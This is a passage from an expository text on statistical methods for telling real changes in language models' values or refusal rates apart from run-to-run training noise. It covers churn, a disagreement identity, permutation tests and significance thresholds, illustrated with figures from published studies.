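In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models and found almost no excess agreement, although those models probably have a lot in common. As they added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed, the estimates of question difficulty changed and excess agreement among OpenAI's models appeared.

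A sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement between models. Jo and colleagues prove this for right-or-wrong answers. Suppose every model gets the same 30% of questions wrong and the rest right. A baseline that assigns each model a 0% chance of answering correctly on those 30% and a 100% chance on the rest reproduces this pattern exactly, while treating the models as independent on every question.

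For this reason, they advise researchers to decide beforehand what the baseline should account for, then try several reasonable baselines and check whether the answers differ. When they did this, the HELM results remained ambiguous. On the larger leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. They took this as evidence that some of the agreement there comes from shared origins.

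### The effect of the questions

The choice of questions also matters. Jo and colleagues varied only the models in their second experiment, but their theory applies equally to questions. If all the questions are very easy, for example, the models will agree on nearly everything, so nobody can tell whether they are alike.

Questions about values usually have no correct answer, so the concepts of accuracy and difficulty don't apply to them directly. Some still produce almost universal agreement, while others are contested. Suppose two models disagree on 1% of uncontroversial questions and 40% of contested ones. They would disagree on about 5% of a test in which one question in ten is contested, and on 20.5% of a test with equal numbers of each. Both figures are correct, so a researcher could argue that the models share the same values or that they do not, depending on which test was used.

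A request for the greatest thing ever in one word leaves the answer almost completely open, so a slight tendency towards "Freedom" or "Love" can decide it. Christian and colleagues point out that short answers limit the kinds of questions they could study. Their results don't show how often the Llama and Gemma families would disagree about a practical decision in which freedom and love conflict, where the details of the case might matter more than either tendency.

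## Run-to-run disagreement as a baseline for detecting a change of values

When a developer replaces a language model with a successor, some answers to questions about values will probably change. Suppose 20 in 100 do. The developer may have altered the model's values, but rerunning the old training procedure might have changed almost as many answers. Researchers need to know how many answers such a rerun would change before they can attribute the 20% to new values.

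Comparing two released models answers a narrower question. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral with their successors, using 5,400 queries in each test. One measure is how much more money a model invests when a case mentions an elite education. A joint test of nine possible differences between predecessor and successor was significant for all four companies, with p-values of 0.005 for Google and below 0.001 for the others.

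This is good evidence that the released models behave differently, so an audit of the old model may not apply to the new one. It doesn't show that the new training procedures tend to produce different behaviour, because each comparison had only one model on each side.

### Churn after a model update

Predictive churn is the disagreement rate between a model and its updated version. For example, an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% could change between 1% and 19% of answers (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*).

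They trained small neural networks on tables of personal data and compared churn with the disagreement from retraining the old model with new seeds. The training data grew from 95% of the dataset to all of it in a small update, and from half to all of it in a large one. The table gives the results for Adult, an income dataset, and for a credit dataset. "Already unstable" means that at least two reruns of the old model gave conflicting answers.

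| | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases already unstable (ambiguity) | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Churn, small update | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Share of that churn already unstable | 73% | 85% |
| Churn, large update | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Share of that churn already unstable | 58% | 47% |

The table omits a third dataset, of mortgage applications, because its figures conflict. The large update changed the predictions for 4.2% of its cases, and 68% of those were reportedly unstable already. That would be 2.9% of all cases, but only 2.1% were reported as unstable.

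Only about one case in 20 was unstable, but these cases included most of the answers that changed after a small update. Rerunning the old procedure before an update can identify many of the answers that are likely to change. If all the old runs agreed on an answer and it changes after the update, the update is more likely to be the cause.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that predictions are generally more sensitive to retraining than to new data, because ambiguity tends to be larger than churn. But ambiguity is measured across many models and churn between only two, so a fairer comparison would use the disagreement rate between two reruns. On Adult, for example, two reruns disagree on at most 4.7% of cases on average, so the large update's 5.8% churn probably exceeds what retraining alone would cause. The small update's 2.8% churn could be above or below the rerun disagreement rate.

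The noise floor also has to be measured again for each procedure. A second type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, had an ambiguity of 12% on Adult and 10% on Credit, about twice as high as the first type or higher.

### Comparing old and new runs

To account for the disagreement that retraining alone causes, researchers need at least two runs of the old training procedure and two of the new one. They can then measure the disagreement rate between the two procedures and within each procedure.

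Take one yes/no item. Across runs, the old procedure produces a "yes" with probability p and the new one with probability q. If the runs are independent, the disagreement rates are

old against new: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq,
old against old: 2p(1 − p),
new against new: 2q(1 − q).

The average of the last two is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the first gives

between-procedure disagreement − mean within-procedure disagreement = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

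If 90% of runs under the old training procedure answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and 60% of runs under the new procedure do, an old run and a new run disagree 42% of the time. Two old runs disagree 18% of the time and two new runs 48%, for an average of 33%. Variation between runs of the same procedure therefore accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points. The other 9 points come from the difference between the two procedures, and equal the square of the gap between their rates of answering yes (0.3² = 0.09).

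The algebra is the same as for separating training randomness from sampling randomness in two assistants' refusals, except that it compares whole procedures instead of individual runs. The probabilities p and q can include sampling randomness, as long as the two answers in each pair come from different runs. Two answers from the same run would disagree too rarely to serve as the baseline.

The baseline must include the disagreement rates within both procedures. Suppose the old procedure says "yes" in half of its runs and the new one always does. An old and a new run disagree 50% of the time, and so do two old runs. A researcher who used only the old runs as a baseline would find no change, although the probability of "yes" rose from 0.5 to 1. New runs never disagree with one another, so the correct baseline is the average of 50% and 0%, or 25%. Subtracting it from the 50% disagreement between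 old and new runs leaves 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 change in probability.

For a whole test, researchers average each rate over the items, and the result is the average of (p − q)². With more than two possible answers, the result for one item is half the sum of (pₖ − qₖ)² over all answers k, where pₖ and qₖ are the two procedures' probabilities of giving answer k.

Excess disagreement can detect changes that don't show up in the overall rate. If half the items move from a 50% chance of refusal to 80% and the other half from 50% to 20%, the overall refusal rate stays at 50%, but the excess disagreement is 0.09. Excess disagreement is much less sensitive than the overall rate to small changes in one direction. If the chance of refusal rises by 5 percentage points on every item, the overall rate rises by 5 points, but the excess disagreement is only 0.0025. Researchers should therefore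 calculate both.

The measure can also miss changes in how answers vary together. Suppose each run of the old procedure refuses a random half of the requests, while half of the new procedure's runs refuse everything and the rest refuse nothing. The chance of refusal is still 50% for every request, so the excess is zero, but a run's overall refusal rate is now far less predictable. Comparing that rate across runs would reveal the change.

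### Runs that share a base model

A successor often starts from the same base model as its predecessor. The two may then agree because they inherited the same accidents of pretraining, which breaks the assumption of independence. If Cov is the covariance between an old run's answer and a new run's answer, coded as 0 or 1, the difference becomes

(p − q)² − 2Cov.

A positive covariance can hide a real change or make the result negative. To avoid this, researchers can calculate all three disagreement rates from pairs that share a base model. The result then measures changes to later training on that base model. If the developer also replaced the base model, researchers need separate pretraining runs for the comparison, because preferences can differ between base models even after identical training on human judgments.

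*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* has data showing how much the baseline matters. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus together with the choices of how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix its sources. The paper's 150 1-billion-parameter models came from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe and two seeds of the same safety training per run. A jailbreak prompt counts as reliable against a model if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often a prompt was reliable against exactly one of two models.

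| Models compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety-training seeds | 10.8% |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining runs | 17.0% |
| Different data recipes | 17.9% |

A researcher who repeated only the safety training would subtract 10.8% from 17.9% and attribute 7.1 points of disagreement to the data recipe. Repeating pretraining leaves only 0.9 points to attribute to the recipe. This corresponds, by the identity, to a typical change of 9 or 10 percentage points in the probability that a prompt is reliable. The 0.9 figure is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap.

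### Items chosen because of the old model's answers

Developers often build tests from prompts on which an earlier model failed. Such a test is biased towards finding an improvement, because some of the failures were specific to that model's training run.

In the same experiment, only 60.9% of the prompts that were reliable against one model were also reliable against a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. If a developer had tested the second model on the first one's worst failures, 39.1% of them would have appeared at least partly fixed, though the training procedure had not changed. Some would fall below the 90% cut-off through sampling or a new safety-training seed alone, since only 75.0% of prompts reliable against one model were reliable against another from the same pretraining run.

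The same problem can make a successor look worse. If every run gives an approved answer with probability 0.8, and researchers keep only the questions to which the old model gave an approved answer, the rate of approved answers will seem to fall from 100% to 80% even though the procedure hasn't changed. Choosing the questions before seeing either model's answers, or using a separate run to choose them, avoids the bias.

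### How large a difference in refusal rates must be

Differences in overall refusal rates are easier to test than differences in individual answers, because each run contributes a single number. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* estimates how far one model's average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts tends to be from the average for its data recipe, and reports a standard error of 3.44 percentage points.

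If two procedures have the same true average and the same spread, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. For a normal distribution, 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so

threshold = 1.96 × 3.44 × √2 ≈ 9.5 points.

With three pretraining runs of each procedure, the standard error of each average falls to 1.99 points and the threshold to about 5.5.

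More generally, let n_B be the number of pretraining runs and n_P the number of times each one goes through safety training. The standard error of a procedure's average is

√( σ_B²/n_B + σ_P²/(n_B n_P) ),

where σ_B is 2.7 points for pretraining and σ_P is 2.1 points for safety training. The next table uses the standard errors reported for these models, except in the last row, which extends the formula beyond the designs that the researchers measured.

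| Pretraining runs per procedure | Safety-training runs on each | Standard error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.99 | 2.8 |

Repeating only the safety training takes much less compute, but even unlimited repeats on one base model would leave a standard error of 2.7 points and a threshold of about 7.5 points.

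The threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection. If the true difference equals the threshold of 9.5 points, the difference measured between two single runs will fall below it about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of about 13.6 points, or 7.9 with three pretraining runs on each side of the comparison.

These calculations are an illustration for 1-billion-parameter models, and the thresholds do not carry over to larger ones. They assume independent runs, roughly normal variation and equal spread in both procedures. They also treat the spread as known, but the 95% interval for the 3.44-point figure runs from 2.96 to 3.88, which puts the first threshold anywhere from 8.2 to 10.8. A developer who estimated the spread from only three runs of each procedure would have to replace 1.96 with 2.78, the value for a t-distribution with four degrees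 of freedom. For the same estimated spread, this would raise the threshold from 5.5 to 7.8 points.

The threshold also depends on the prompts and the judge. On harmless prompts, the standard error for one model was 4.51 points, which gives a threshold of 12.5. The language model that served as the study's main judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which a correction based on an audit of those labels lowered to 27.8%. If the same correction applied to every model, 9.5 points on the judge's scale would be only about 5 points in reality.

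### Noise floors that leave out retraining

Researchers often measure a noise floor by testing the same model repeatedly, which takes much less compute than retraining it. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how models count objects in images, uses the same 1.96 × σ × √2 formula. Three repeats of every model and condition gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points and a threshold of 1.93. The paper states that its repeats measure only sampling variation. The spread for individual models and conditions ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points, so a single threshold was too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

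*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also begins by measuring how much its results vary when the same models are tested again. For a test of self-interest, 40 models answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. To measure the effect of harmful fine-tuning data, the study compares each model fine-tuned on such data with one fine-tuned on harmless data, which controls for changes that any fine-tuning would cause. But asking one model twice cannot show how much its answers would change if researchers repeated its fine-tuning.

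The usual error bar covers only sampling error, so it can leave out a large amount of variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated fine-tuning with new seeds while keeping the data, settings and benchmark fixed. Even with the models answering at temperature 0, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar.

A developer who cannot afford to repeat pretraining might use the last few checkpoints of one run to identify noisy tests. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between a run's final checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds. The R², the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, was 0.82 for differences in initial weights and 0.86 for differences in data order.

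Neighbouring checkpoints usually differ much less than separate training runs do, even if the two kinds of noise are highly correlated. Developers would have to repeat some training runs to find the right multiplier for converting checkpoint noise to run-to-run noise, and the multiplier for benchmarks might not apply to questions about values.

### Permuting the run labels

A permutation test uses the runs themselves to show what chance can produce, so it needs no estimate of the spread from elsewhere. With three old runs and three new ones, it has three steps:

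1. Calculate the difference between the old and new runs, such as the difference in their average refusal rates.
2. Relabel the six runs in every possible way, always calling three of them old and three new, and recalculate the difference each time.
3. Find the share of these splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the procedures are equivalent, the labels are arbitrary, so the real split should not be unusual among the possible splits. But there are only 20 ways to choose three runs from six. Suppose the old runs refuse 61%, 63% and 64% of requests and the new ones refuse 66%, 68% and 71%. Every new run refuses more than every old run, which gives the smallest possible p-value. That is 1/20, or 0.05, if the direction was predicted in advance. Otherwise the reverse split counts too, and the p-value is 0.10. It would still be 0.10 if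 the new runs refused 95%, 96% and 97% of requests.

Swapping all the labels leaves the excess disagreement from the identity unchanged, so it has no direction. With three runs on each side, its p-value therefore cannot be lower than 0.10, however different the procedures are. The table shows how this limit changes with the number of runs.

| Old runs | New runs | Possible splits | Smallest p-value for excess disagreement |
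|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Adding a seventh run helps as much as adding both a seventh and an eighth, because when the two groups differ in size, swapping them doesn't produce another permitted split.

Researchers could instead shuffle the two models' answers to each question, which gives a very large number of permutations even with one run of each, but this would only test whether these two models answer differently. To test whether the procedures differ, they have to shuffle whole runs. If several runs share a base model and the new procedure uses a different one, the test has to keep those runs together because they are not independent examples of pretraining.

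Averaging over a few runs does not remove disagreement on contested questions either. Banerjee and colleagues point out that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still give different answers when the vote is close. If each run returns "yes" with probability 0.9, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, and two majority votes of three runs each disagree 5% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, majority voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 46%.

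### Equally good models when there is no correct answer

Predictive multiplicity concerns models that perform about equally well, but questions about values seldom have an agreed measure of performance. The review of multiplicity by Ganesh and colleagues gives a more general definition, in which researchers choose a list of measures and a tolerance for each. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they are within tolerance on every measure, and they exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a chosen amount on some other measure.

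For two assistants, the list might include tests of mathematics and coding, and the other measure might be how often they put honesty before kindness. With this list, an assistant trained to flatter users could belong to the same Rashomon set as one trained to be frank, and the difference between their values would count as multiplicity even though their developers caused it deliberately.

Adding the honesty test to the list creates the opposite problem. If the tolerance is two points, the definition ensures that no two models in the set differ by more than two points on their overall honesty scores, though they could still conflict on individual questions. Agreement with human preferences is a possible compromise, but people disagree, and a model that matches the majority may differ from a minority on the questions that minority cares about most.

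The definition also doesn't always sort models into consistent groups. If models A, B and C score 80%, 81% and 82% and the tolerance is one point, A is within tolerance of B, and B is within tolerance of C, but A is not within tolerance of C. Measuring every model against one reference avoids this, but the result then depends on the choice of reference.

A noise floor avoids some of these difficulties because the identity contains no measure of accuracy. Estimating the floor requires only several runs of each procedure and a rule for excluding failed runs. A sensible rule is to keep the runs that would have passed the developer's release tests, as long as the same tests apply to the old and new procedures.

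The procedure also includes how the developer chooses which model to release. Suppose a developer trains five models and releases the one that refuses most. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 3.44 points between runs, the released model's rate would be about 4 points above the average run's. Comparing it with a baseline of unselected runs would make this difference look like an effect of the training data or method.

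### Changes within the noise floor

A difference below the threshold may still be real. If one old run and one new run differ by 4 points, and the threshold is 9.5, the 95% interval for the true difference extends from −5.5 to 13.5 points, which is consistent with both no change and a large change.

To show that a change is small, researchers first have to set a limit on what counts as small. If the limit is 5 points, the whole interval for the difference has to fall between −5 and 5. The margin of error is 9.5 points with one run of each procedure and 5.5 with three, so neither is enough, whatever the observed difference. With twelve pretraining runs of each, the margin is 2.8, and researchers could show that the change is small if the observed difference were no more than 2.2 points.

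A difference that arose by chance can also matter. If an unlucky seed makes a released model's refusal rate on harmful requests 3 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, the model will answer 30,000 more of every million such requests. Those answers are just as dangerous even if another training run would have refused. The noise floor helps identify the cause of a change, but the decision to release a model depends on how it behaves.

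Small changes can also accumulate. If refusal rates fall by 3 points in each of five successive releases, no single drop exceeds the threshold for three runs, but the total drop is 15 points. Comparing each model with an early release as well as with its predecessor would make the trend easier to detect.

An overall rate may also hide a large change in one category of request. This happened when Llama learned from a shared error in judges' verdicts to stop naming the capitals of former states. Testing each category separately can reveal such changes but produces more false alarms. With 20 independent categories and a 95% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

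### Variation from the wording of questions

Rewording a question can change a model's answer without any retraining. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different prompts produce similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions, varying details such as the order of the answer options.

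On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Pythia-12B had an accuracy of 28.2%, with a spread of only 0.4 points across prompts. Yet its answers to 50% of the questions depended on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its answers to about 20% of the questions did. Like ambiguity across training runs, these percentages can only grow as researchers try more prompts. The chance that two random prompts give the same answer, which the paper calls self-consistency, is easier to compare with run-to-run disagreement.

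These models are old and did badly on the questions, so they may have been guessing more than a current assistant would. But individual answers can also change for reasons other than guessing while the overall score stays about the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) distinguishes questions that a model gets right only after rewording from questions that it gets wrong only after rewording, and these changes can cancel out in the overall score.

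Using the same wording for the old and new models removes any effect that the wording has on both equally. It does not remove effects specific to one of them. A successor might react more strongly to the word "illegal", for example, and so refuse more often on a test that uses it. Suppose that such reactions make the difference between the two procedures vary by a standard deviation of 4 points from one wording to another. With one run of each procedure and one wording, the threshold becomes

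1.96 × √( 2 × 3.44² + 4² ) ≈ 12.3 points.

Averaging over ten wordings reduces it to about 9.9. More wordings cannot bring it below 9.5, because the variation between training runs remains.

Varying the wording also helps show whether a change is in values at all. If the successor puts honesty before kindness more often across many differently worded dilemmas, a change in its priorities is a plausible explanation. If the difference reverses when researchers swap the order of the options, the change is probably in how the successor responds to the question's format.
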